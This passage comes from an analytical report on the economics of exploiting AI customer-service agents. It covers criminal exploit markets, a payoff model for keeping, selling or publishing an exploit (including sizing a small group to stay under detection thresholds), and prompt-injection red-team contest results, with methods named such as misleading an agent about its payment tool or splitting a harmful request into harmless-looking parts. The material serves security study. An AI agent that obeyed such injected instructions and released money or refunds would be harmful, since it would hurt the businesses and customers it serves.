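Some people find similar weaknesses and report them for money. Inti De Ceukelaire, who works for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in bounties by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends, according to *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026). He presented the work at DEF CON, a security conference.

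He also found a flaw in a common feature that emails customers a copy of their conversation. Some companies' systems did not properly check who was asking and, as in the Instagram case, did not verify a stranger's claim about an email address. This let him make a chatbot send a deceptive message to somebody else from the company's own address. Criminals value such messages because the recipient has good reason to trust the sender.

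De Ceukelaire's earnings of $50,000 are the only firm price in these cases for knowledge of how to exploit a support agent. They come from several bounties, so the price of a single exploit is unknown, and the companies were paying to prevent harm rather than to profit from it. One skilled person found enough faults to earn this much without automated scanning tools, which suggests that Meta was not the only company to give an agent powers without adequate checks.

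### Which cases show a market

Only the Instagram case shows a criminal market, though De Ceukelaire's bounties are an example of a lawful one. ChipotlAI Max was a prank that many people admired, and the people who got recipes and code from Amazon's chatbot were mostly showing off what it would do. The Chevrolet case was one man's prank, and the British discount and the car buy-back each involved a single customer.

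| Case | What people obtained | How the method spread | Did anyone sell anything? | Time to patch | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2026 | Accounts and usernames | Videos and screenshots on Telegram | Thieves offered usernames for sale; no known sale of the method | 44 days after the first breach; tool disabled on the day of discovery | Up to 20,225 accounts; no figure in dollars |
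| Chipotle, 2026 | Coding help, though the company denies it | Social media, then code on GitHub | No known sale | Within weeks in March; "quickly" after the June publicity | None published |
| Amazon, 2026 | Code and a recipe | Social media | No known sale | Not reported | None published |
| Chatbot emails, 2026 | Messages sent from companies' own addresses | Conference talk and article | Yes, to the companies, through bug bounties | Not reported | None reported, apart from bounties of over $50,000 |
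| British shop, 2026 (unverified) | An 80 per cent discount | No sign that it spread | No | Not reported | £6,400 in revenue if the order was real and £8,000 was the full price |
| Car buy-back, 2026 | An offer that the dealer withdrew | No sign that it spread | No | Not applicable | None known |
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | A promise of a $1 car | Screenshots on social media | No | Not reported | No car lost |

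The public cases are a biased sample. Pranksters publish their successes because they want attention, but thieves have strong reason to keep a profitable weakness secret, and businesses have little reason to announce that their agent gave money away. Meta had to report the Instagram thefts because American states require companies to disclose breaches of personal data. A shop whose agent had issued thousands of false refunds would usually have no such duty, so the lack of a public refund case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

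## When is an exploit kept, sold or published?

Someone who finds an exploit can use it quietly, sell it, let others use it for a share of the proceeds, or post it for anyone to copy. A sale is hard to arrange, even though it appears to offer quick money at little risk. The buyer wants to know that the method works before paying, but has no need to pay once the seller has explained it. If the seller explains nothing, the buyer can't tell whether the exploit exists.

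Economists divide this problem into adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection happens before a deal, when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and the bad ones take over the market. Moral hazard happens after a deal, when one side breaks it because it expects no punishment. For example, a seller might sell an "exclusive" method to a hundred people, or a buyer might use the method successfully and then claim it failed.

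### Why open markets fill with cheats

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of adverse selection, using second-hand cars as its example. Owners know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car 50 per cent more than its owner does. Every car should find a buyer, but at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and buyers will pay only $562.50. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

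Adverse selection is a bigger problem for exploits than for used cars, because the owner of a good exploit can make money by using it. Someone who could earn $5,000 from an exploit won't sell it for $500. The exploits on sale at $500 are therefore mostly ones that don't work or that their owners can't use.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio applied this reasoning to public chat rooms where criminals advertised stolen card numbers, bank logins and hacking tools. They started by asking why, in one exchange, 40,000 financial accounts with a face value of $10 million were valued at less than $500. If the accounts were as good as advertised, somebody should have offered far more.

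They answered that the chat rooms were full of "rippers", people who take payment and deliver nothing. Exposed rippers could return under new nicknames. Sellers posted screenshots of account balances as proof, but anyone could fake those. Even the software that criminals bought was often a trap, since some kits for making fake bank websites secretly sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

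Herley and Florêncio compare the risk of meeting a ripper to a tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card number is worth $35 to a buyer on average but sells for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money, and a fraction q of sellers are rippers, then

$35 × (1 − q) − $3.50 = $3.50,

which makes q 0.8. Four out of five sellers would be cheats. Out of every 1,000 sales, the rippers would collect $2,800 and the honest sellers $700. The 80 per cent figure comes from the assumed prices, and nobody has measured the real one. None of the earlier studies that the two researchers reviewed had observed a single sale being completed.

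"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" concludes that the criminal economy has two tiers. People with reliable partners trade among themselves and so avoid losses to cheats. The open market is left to newcomers, people looking for partners, people selling things they can't turn into money, and the cheats who prey on them all. Heavy activity on a forum is therefore poor evidence that its trade is profitable.

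### Markets that work

Some criminal markets have rules that keep out most cheats. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied a Russian forum where people traded exploits for Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software between 2010 and 2017. Allodi needed about six months to get in, because the administrators checked whether applicants were already active on related forums. The forum punished traders who cheated, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until both sides have kept their promises.

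Sellers there could also describe an exploit without giving it away, by quoting the public reference number that security researchers assign to each known software flaw. From the number, buyers could learn what the exploit attacked and how serious the flaw was, but not how to attack it. In a small sample of advertisements, five of the nine that quoted such numbers showed signs of a sale, compared with one of the five that described nothing. The administrators blocked a $3,000 sale because the exploit was about to become public and buyers could soon get it free.

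Allodi found 22 sellers offering 89 exploits, at estimated prices of $150 to $8,000 each. The median price was about $2,000, while most of Google's rewards for reporting flaws in its Chrome browser were $1,000 or less. A criminal seller can also sell the same exploit repeatedly, but a company pays for a report only once.

The forum's exploits also turned up in real attacks. Exploits that were sold in cheaper packages, and those that members discussed more, were more likely to appear in the security company Symantec's records of widespread attacks. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the forum's exploits were not mostly fakes.

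An exploit against one shop's agent is harder to advertise. It has no public reference number, and a description such as "ask for the late-parcel credit twice" reveals the whole method. The seller can name the shop and the amount, as refund vendors do on their menus, but the buyer has to trust the seller about the rest.

*You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 criminal forums to find out which rules matter most. The researchers searched the forums for 836 aliases of people who had faced cybercrime charges. They counted a forum as successful if at least one of those people had traded there in the goods or services that led to the charges. Nine of the 23 forums met this criterion.

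The successful forums had more in common with one another than the unsuccessful ones did. They more often vetted their sellers and had a working system for settling disputes. The only feature that was statistically significant by itself was having neutral administrators, who didn't trade on the forum they ran. An administrator who also sells goods has a reason to promote them and to rule against competitors.

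With 28 features and only 23 forums, one significant result could be a coincidence. The method also misses any forum whose criminals were never caught, and the researchers recorded the forums' rules in 2022 and 2023, after the crimes took place.

They also describe an episode that shows how wary experienced buyers can be. In July 2022 somebody advertised stolen government spyware for an eight-figure sum. Members of one forum demanded a large deposit as proof of commitment, and another forum banned the seller after he asked for part of the money to bypass escrow.

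### Trust on Telegram

Much of the trade described in earlier sections takes place on Telegram, where rules are harder to enforce. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy* (2025), Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues at Eindhoven and Cambridge analysed 1,116,071 messages from 167 criminal communities. They found 11 ways of signalling trust, including vouches, escrow, free samples and warranties. Campobasso and colleagues had found 28 on forums.

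The signals were also unevenly spread. More than 99 per cent of the vouches in communities selling cyberattack tools came from one community. In a simulation of 10,000 people browsing for something to buy, about 70 per cent saw five or fewer signals per community.

In 300 messages that the researchers checked by hand, paid offers contained an average of 0.70 trust signals and free offers 0.09. Only 4 per cent of the messages in tutorial communities offered anything for sale, compared with 88 per cent in communities for fraud tools. The tutorial figure is based on very few messages, but it suggests that people often give methods away and charge for the tools and services needed to use them.

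Private groups emphasize secure payment more and reputation less. Ricaldi and colleagues suggest that members of these groups may already know one another, which would fit Herley and Florêncio's upper tier. The researchers couldn't tell whether any of the signals prevent fraud, because they saw what sellers promised but not what buyers received.

People also give material away for their own benefit. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) examined 339 Telegram channels, with more than 23.8 million subscribers in total, whose owners gave away stolen logins, pirated software and hacking tools, often to attract customers for paid products. But 28.1 per cent of the links they shared led to phishing attacks, and 38 per cent of the program files contained malware. Most of the subscribers' emoji reactions to these posts were positive, which suggests that they didn't notice.

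### Why payment by results helps

Refund vendors avoid much of the seller's problem by charging a share of the refund after it arrives. The client doesn't have to judge the method, because a vendor whose method fails earns nothing. The vendor can also keep the method secret by handling the conversation with the shop. An incompetent vendor therefore has less to gain than someone who sells worthless guides.

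The drawbacks for the vendor are that the client may not pay and that every claim takes time, whereas the seller of a written guide can sell a thousand copies with no extra work.

According to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018), brokers who buy secret software flaws typically pay half the price at once, a quarter after 30 days if nobody else has discovered the flaw, and the last quarter after another 30 days. A seller who secretly sells the flaw to others makes its discovery more likely and risks losing half the money. This discourages secret resale even though the broker cannot detect it directly.

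Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold hacking tools to governments, show other ways of building trust. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) used them for one of the first public case studies of this trade. A passage that Misovic (2015) reposted to a mailing list describes how the company got three days to test an exploit before completing its first purchase from a new seller. The seller charged about three times as much for an exclusive exploit as for one he could sell again, so non-exclusive sales would earn him more only if he made more than three.

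A three-day test works when the buyer is a company that expects to buy again. An anonymous buyer on Telegram could use a shop exploit for three days, make most of the money it would ever bring in, and disappear.

### What a crowd does to an exploit

Even an honest seller has to decide how many people should have the method. A simple model, created for this report with invented numbers, can show why that choice matters.

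Suppose that m people use an exploit. Each makes a attempts a day, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success is worth v. The business therefore loses m × a × p × v a day. Putting that rate into the first section's formula, with D as the detection threshold and R as the response delay in days, gives

total loss = D + m × a × p × v × R.

If everyone starts together and does equally well, dividing by m gives

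average take per user = D ÷ m + a × p × v × R.

Suppose each person makes two attempts a day, half of them succeed, and each success is worth $100. The business notices after losing $5,000 and takes two days to respond.

| Users | Loss per day | Time until the business notices | Total loss | Average take per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 50 days | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 5 days | $7,000 | $700 |
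| 100 | $10,000 | 12 hours | $25,000 | $250 |
| 5,000 | $500,000 | 14 minutes | $1,005,000 | $201 |

Each user makes $100 a day, regardless of how many others use the exploit. More users reduce each user's total earnings only by ending the exploit sooner, after about two days rather than 52. The business loses more than 140 times as much with 5,000 users as with ten.

Such a jump is plausible. eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* reports that the use of an exploit for popular software can rise as much as 100,000-fold once it becomes public. Promotion errors that went viral have drawn thousands of people within hours or days.

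The response delay accounts for almost all of the million-dollar loss. If the business could stop the exploit within an hour of noticing it, 5,000 users would cost it about $25,800 and make about $5 each, while ten users would make about $504 each. A fast response therefore gives exploiters a much stronger reason to keep a method secret. With a two-day delay, each of them makes at least $200 however many people use the exploit, so sharing it costs them less.

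### The finder's choices

The finder's expected return from each choice follows from the same numbers. For a sale, assume the buyer will use the method alone and, as in Herley and Florêncio's example, wants to double the money at risk. If four out of five sellers are cheats, a method worth $5,200 will sell for 0.2 × $5,200 ÷ 2, or $520. In a well-run market where one seller in ten is a cheat, the price rises to $2,340. For commission, assume a rate of 20 per cent, within the range refund vendors charge.

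| What the finder does | What the finder receives | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method | $5,200 | Over 52 days |
| Sells it once in a market full of cheats | $520 | At once |
| Sells it once in a well-run market | $2,340 | At once |
| Takes 20 per cent from 10 users | $1,400 | Over 7 days |
| Takes 20 per cent from 105 users | $5,200 | Over about 2.5 days |
| Publishes it and joins a crowd of 5,000 | $201 and some status | Over 2 days |

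A finder who can use the method has little reason to sell it once, even in the well-run market, so those who do sell probably lack the time, the accounts or the willingness to take the risk themselves. The buyer also has to worry that the seller will sell it again. One more user would cut the first buyer's earnings from $5,200 to $2,700, so a believable promise of exclusivity is worth up to $2,500 to that buyer.

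A finder who shares a method for a commission earns as much as by keeping it only if at least 105 people use it. In principle, 5,000 users would bring in far more, since 20 per cent of what they take is $201,000. But strangers who already have the instructions can refuse to pay. The finder would need to collect from about 2.6 per cent of them to earn as much as by keeping the method.

A finder who publishes an exploit at the start gains admiration but earns about $5,000 less than by keeping it secret. Publishing later costs much less. A finder who works alone for 49 days has already made $4,900 and, after publishing, can still earn about $200 during the response delay. The total of $5,100 is only $100 less than the finder would make by staying silent, and the business still loses about $1 million. A finder who suspects that an exploit will soon stop working can therefore publish it at almost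 no cost, and the other people using it make the finder harder to spot.

The Instagram thefts began about six weeks before reports that the method was spreading on Telegram. They would fit this pattern if the early users deliberately kept the method secret.

### Attempt costs, resale discounts and punishment

The figures so far treat $100 taken from the business as $100 in the user's pocket. An earlier section valued an exploit at n × (p × c − k), where n is the number of attempts before a patch, c is the cash from each success and k is the cost of each attempt. The model can supply n:

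n = D ÷ (m × p × v) + a × R.

Suppose the exploit yields gift cards that sell for 70 per cent of face value, and each attempt costs $2. An average attempt earns (0.5 × $70) − $2, or $33. Someone working alone gets 104 attempts and makes $3,432. Each of ten users gets 14 attempts and makes $462. In the crowd of 5,000, each person gets about four attempts and makes $133.

The business loses as much as before, because it has to honour the gift cards at full value. But each user's upfront cost now affects who joins. If the exploit only works with an established customer account that costs $150, buying one is worthwhile to join a group of ten but not a crowd of 5,000. This limit doesn't apply to an exploit that works with any new account.

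The risk of punishment can work in the same way. If each user has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $10,000, the expected cost is $100. That leaves a member of the crowd with $33 on average, which may not seem worth the risk, while the person working alone still has more than $3,300. But if the risk applies to each attempt, someone who makes 104 attempts is much more likely to have to pay than someone who makes four.

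These sums also assume that people know the risk, which many customers in the Chase cheque rush apparently didn't.

### When nobody notices a small group

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a business notices an exploit when the total loss reaches a fixed amount. Many losses are hard to tell apart from ordinary refunds and discounts, and staff may look only for sudden jumps. Suppose the business investigates only when an exploit costs it $2,000 in one day. Ten users taking $1,000 a day between them would never trigger an investigation, and after a year they would have taken $365,000, or $36,500 each before costs.

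With a daily threshold, the finder would earn the most by recruiting a small, disciplined group of 19 people and refusing everyone else, because a twentieth user would reach the limit. A 20 per cent commission from the 19 would bring in $138,700 a year, nearly four times what the finder could make alone. Commission needed more than a hundred users to match what the finder would earn by keeping the method when the threshold was a fixed total.

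The business might never learn about its worst exploit, because the losses would look like a slightly high refund rate. The group of 19 people would cost it $693,500 in a year, more than two-thirds of what the crowd of 5,000 took in two days, but only the crowd would make the news.

A group that shares an exploit is hard to hold together because any member can sell the method or invite friends. Each member gains from letting in one more paying user, but everyone loses if the method is discovered. The problem gets worse as the group grows, which may be one reason vendors prefer to carry out claims themselves rather than teach the method.

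Other assumptions would also change the results:

- **Publicity can alert the business.** Its staff may see the posts before the losses reach the threshold. Publishing a method would then end it even sooner than the model predicts.
- **The crowd can keep growing.** If 5,000 users become 10,000 on the second day of the response, the total loss rises from about $1 million to about $1.5 million.
- **Success rates can fall.** A shop may become suspicious when it hears the same story repeatedly, which protects it from copied scripts more than from an individual who keeps changing the story.
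- **Users differ.** A few people with many accounts could take most of the money, so the average would overstate what a typical user makes.

### Exploits that wear out at different speeds

An exploit can also stop working for reasons unrelated to its users. The business may replace its software, or someone else may find the same weakness and post it online. This makes waiting riskier, which can give the finder a good reason to sell.

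If the finder who makes $100 a day alone, before costs, faces a 10 per cent chance each day that the exploit will be gone the next, the expected take falls from $5,200 to about $1,000. A buyer with ten accounts can work ten times as fast and would still expect to make about $5,200 in total. In the well-run market, such a buyer could pay about $2,350, more than twice what the finder expects to make alone. Both gain from the sale because the buyer can make more from the exploit before it disappears.

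In the market full of cheats, the same buyer would offer only about $520, so the finder would do better to keep the method. A quick sale therefore depends on an exploit that is becoming less effective, a buyer with more accounts than the finder, and a market where they can trust each other.

Real exploits lose value at different speeds. Allodi estimated that an exploit for Oracle's Java software that was 1 per cent older was priced about 1.4 per cent lower. The prices of Microsoft and Adobe exploits hardly fell with age. The Java estimate is shaky because it comes from only five exploits, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Around 2013, web browsers began to block Java add-ons and Oracle tightened Java's default security settings, and the supply of new Java exploits then dropped sharply.

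Sellers on the Russian forum also reused exploits quickly. When an exploit reappeared in another package, it did so within 184 days in three-quarters of cases. Allodi takes this as a sign that commercial interest in an exploit is short-lived. Some sellers rented out collections of exploits and replaced those that stopped working, so customers were paying for continued access more than for any particular exploit.

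How long an exploit against a deployed agent lasts depends on the kind of weakness it uses. A jailbreak's exact wording may stop working whenever the business changes its model, even if nobody has noticed the abuse, so its finder has reason to use or sell it quickly. A missing check in a refund tool can remain through many model changes, so it is better suited to a small group that shares the proceeds. A generous refund policy may last for years, and a vendor can make steady sales from it.

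Secrecy can slow an exploit's loss of value but can't stop it. The Discord users who asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly could delay discovery by the developer, but they couldn't stop a stranger from finding the same trick independently. A finder therefore gains less by waiting when more people are testing the agent.

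## How quickly do crowds find weaknesses in AI agents?

A crowd can find in a day a weakness that might take one person months. Most of the evidence comes from red-team competitions, which reward people for making an AI system fail. The strongest models now resist nearly all the attacks that worked in earlier contests, but attackers who keep adapting their methods can still succeed.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

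If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Attempts | q = 1 in 100 | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 39.3% |

If each attempt has probability q of succeeding, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. When q is one in a thousand, a person who tries five times a day will need about 200 days on average. If a thousand people each try five times a day, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds on the first day.

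A business can easily miss such a weakness in its own tests. A team that makes 500 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and might then conclude that the agent is safe.

### How current models perform

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a test by Gray Swan, an American company that runs red-team competitions. The test reuses 1,804 attacks from those competitions. All are indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

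A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time, and most of the others failed between 24 and 53 per cent of the time. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) described an earlier version of the test in July. OpenAI's models did better in that test than some of these models, with figures of 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent for Luna, a less capable version that a cost-conscious business might choose.

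These figures depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts in July and 4.8 per cent in September. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the rise.

Fable 5.1 did much worse against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained to improve through practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31 of them. When Anthropic added detectors that look for injected instructions, the number fell to 18. Shade had an unusual advantage because it had practised on the same scenarios against older Claude models. Without the detectors, Shade succeeded in only seven scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so a business can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to attack.

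### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand attempts

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that model after one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The table compares these figures with the formula's predictions.

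| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Actual result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77.5% (31 of 40 scenarios) | Anthropic |

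The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, partly because it uses an average success rate when rates can differ widely between scenarios. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 attempts, even though the attacker can never succeed in half the scenarios.

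Copied ideas have a similar effect. If 5,000 people paste the same message from a Telegram channel, they are mostly testing one idea. In the extreme case where an idea either always works or never does, 5,000 attempts based on 20 ideas count as only 20 attempts. If q is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 2 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

Repeating the same idea helps an attacker a little, because a model's responses vary. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated this effect for a small open model that was very easy to attack. Ten varied attempts succeeded at least once 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for one message sent ten times.

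Automated attackers also repeat themselves. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study in which one attack tool found 7,132 successful attacks against a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection to make it more resistant. At worst, new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 hard tests against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 of 40 against the other copy. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but three of the study's four comparisons showed the same pattern.

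Copying makes a crowd slower to discover a new weakness than its size suggests. But once someone finds one, copying lets everyone else use it without searching.

### What two large competitions found

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, held the larger of two well-documented competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it. Contestants attacked simulated agents that had tools and written policies, including a medical clerk told not to reveal one patient's records to another.

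*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor competition that used only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final reply.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
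| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.77 | About $4.63 |

Contestants successfully attacked every model in both contests. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found no successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios.

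The averages of 29 and 31 attempts include attempts by people reusing a method that had already worked, so they don't show how many attempts a first success takes. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes as well as speed, so contestants had good reason to reuse what worked.

The 2025 paper's most quoted finding, that most agents fail within 10 to 100 attempts, has a similar limitation because the researchers were rerunning 4,700 of the best attacks. One attempt was enough in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, and for most models ten were enough in nearly all of them. This shows how quickly someone who already has proven attacks could succeed, but a beginner would probably need much longer.

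Attacks through direct conversation succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time on average in 2025, compared with 27.1 per cent for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an unauthorised refund, the rates were 4.2 per cent for direct conversation and 36.8 per cent for hidden instructions. A shop whose agent reads customers' attachments or product reviews may therefore be at more risk than one whose agent reads only the chat.

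In the 2026 study, successes against each model built up fairly steadily, though they jumped for some models when somebody found a reusable method. Contestants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, so adding one expert to such a crowd may matter more than adding a thousand beginners.

Gray Swan now repeats the contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan then launched its largest competition, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

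Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that breaking AI models had become harder. In the first contest, in September 2024, the weakest models often failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. The best contestant was a Melbourne lawyer. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

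### Attacks that work on several models

An attack found on one model often works on others, especially if the first model was hard to break. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the contest. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

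A likely explanation is that simple tricks work on weak models, but developers have trained stronger models to resist them. An attack that defeats a strong model has to use a weakness that this training didn't remove, and other models often share that weakness. The 2025 paper also found that models from the same company tended to fail in similar ways. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of the attacks in that contest worked on other models.

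Some attacks also work in many situations with only a few words changed. In the 2026 contest, one user submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. One person's discovery may therefore expose every shop that uses the same model, though each shop's tools and checks would still limit what an attacker could take.

Proven attacks don't work every time, but an exploit that often fails can still be worth buying. When the researchers repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded. At a 50 per cent success rate, a buyer who made three independent attempts would have an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

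### Paying to persuade Freysa

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cash prize and had instructions never to give it away. From 22 November 2024, anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to release the money. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, the first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78 per cent with each message, up to $4,500. The prize started at $3,000 and grew by 70 per cent of every fee.

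The game lasted a week at most. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported on 29 November that a player had won by misleading Freysa about the purpose of its payment tool. A later article in The Block put the prize at $47,316.05, after 482 attempts by 195 players, and the final fee at $449.22. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives a final fee of $444.36. The players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency, so the sources may have used different exchange rates.

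One win in 482 attempts suggests a success rate of about 0.2 per cent, but a single win is very weak evidence of the true rate. Even if the attempts were independent, that rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 19,000 to one in 130.

The game is better evidence of how money affects effort. A message is worth buying if its chance of success multiplied by the prize is more than the fee. At the start, a message cost $10 and the prize was $3,000, so a player needed a one-in-300 chance of winning to break even. By the end, the player needed about a one-in-105 chance because the fee had risen faster than the prize, which discouraged casual guesses.

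The growing prize also made preparation more worthwhile. If several hours of work raise the chance of success by two percentage points, that work is worth $60 when the prize is $3,000 and $946 when it is $47,316. Players seem to have prepared more as the prize grew. According to *Tricking an AI Out of $50,000*, people sent simple greetings when messages were cheap, then tried more inventive approaches, such as fake security warnings.

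If the fee had stayed at $10, a one-in-4,700 chance of winning would have justified sending a message by the end, and the crowd would probably have sent many more. Customers don't normally pay to message a shop's support agent, so an attacker there can both prepare carefully and make many guesses. But Freysa's players had an advantage over a shop's customers because, as Willison notes, anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code before playing.

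### What AI developers pay for weaknesses

AI developers also pay people directly for weaknesses through bug bounties. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that defeats all ten levels of a test on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) then offered $25,000 to the first person to do the same with GPT-5, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

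In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the main reward to $50,000 and made the scheme a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company also raised its rewards for security flaws, to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones.

When only the first team to succeed is paid, each team's expected reward is much smaller than the prize. If 20 equally skilled teams compete for $25,000 and one is certain to win, each expects to win $1,250 on average. A team that expects to spend two weeks on the problem may not enter. By contrast, Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 over a few weekends by finding faults in companies' customer-service chatbots.

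Developers also pay for testing whether or not it finds anything, and these contracts provide better evidence of the effort involved. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they produced a complete working attack by splitting the work into harmless-looking parts and getting a weaker model to supply what was missing.

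If each of the 6,500 requests had been an independent attempt at a universal jailbreak, finding none would suggest a success rate below about one in 2,200. But the requests came from one team and probably shared many ideas, so the true rate could be higher. The result also applies only to cybersecurity tasks, so it doesn't show whether a customer could talk a shop's agent into paying a refund.

### From contests to real businesses

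Contestants have several advantages over real attackers. They face no legal risk, and the organisers tell them what counts as success. In the 2026 contest, they could read the conversation before planting their instructions and see the result immediately. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contest's success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Anthropic adds that real attackers don't know how a business has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

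Real attackers also have advantages that contestants lack. The 2026 contest allowed only one set of planted instructions per attempt, while a customer can keep talking for an hour and change their story after each refusal. An agent may also run for months with the same weakness. Attackers can also make much more money. Both contests offered an average of about $86 per participant, less than a tenth of a typical refund advertised by vendors.

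The search's profitability depends partly on the cost of each attempt. If an attempt costs k dollars and succeeds with probability q, finding a working method costs an average of k ÷ q. If q is one in a thousand and each attempt requires a $2 account, the average cost is $2,000. Someone who could then make $5,200 alone, as in the previous section's example, would still profit. If each attempt uses up an established account that costs $150, the average cost rises to $150,000, and the search makes sense only for a group that expects to take far more.

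We can learn little from the contests about missing checks in a business's own software, such as the one Meta blamed for the Instagram thefts. An ordinary customer could find such a fault by accident, so a model's score in a red-team competition is a poor guide to how long the fault will stay hidden.

A crowd of attackers may not need many people. Gray Swan's contest rules require a human to direct any AI system that a contestant uses, but criminals don't have to follow those rules. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests an attack system made of eight teams of two AI agents. Each agent can make up to 20 trial attacks, for a total of up to 320. If 320 attacks were independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 27 per cent.

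## What changes when software replaces the human representative?

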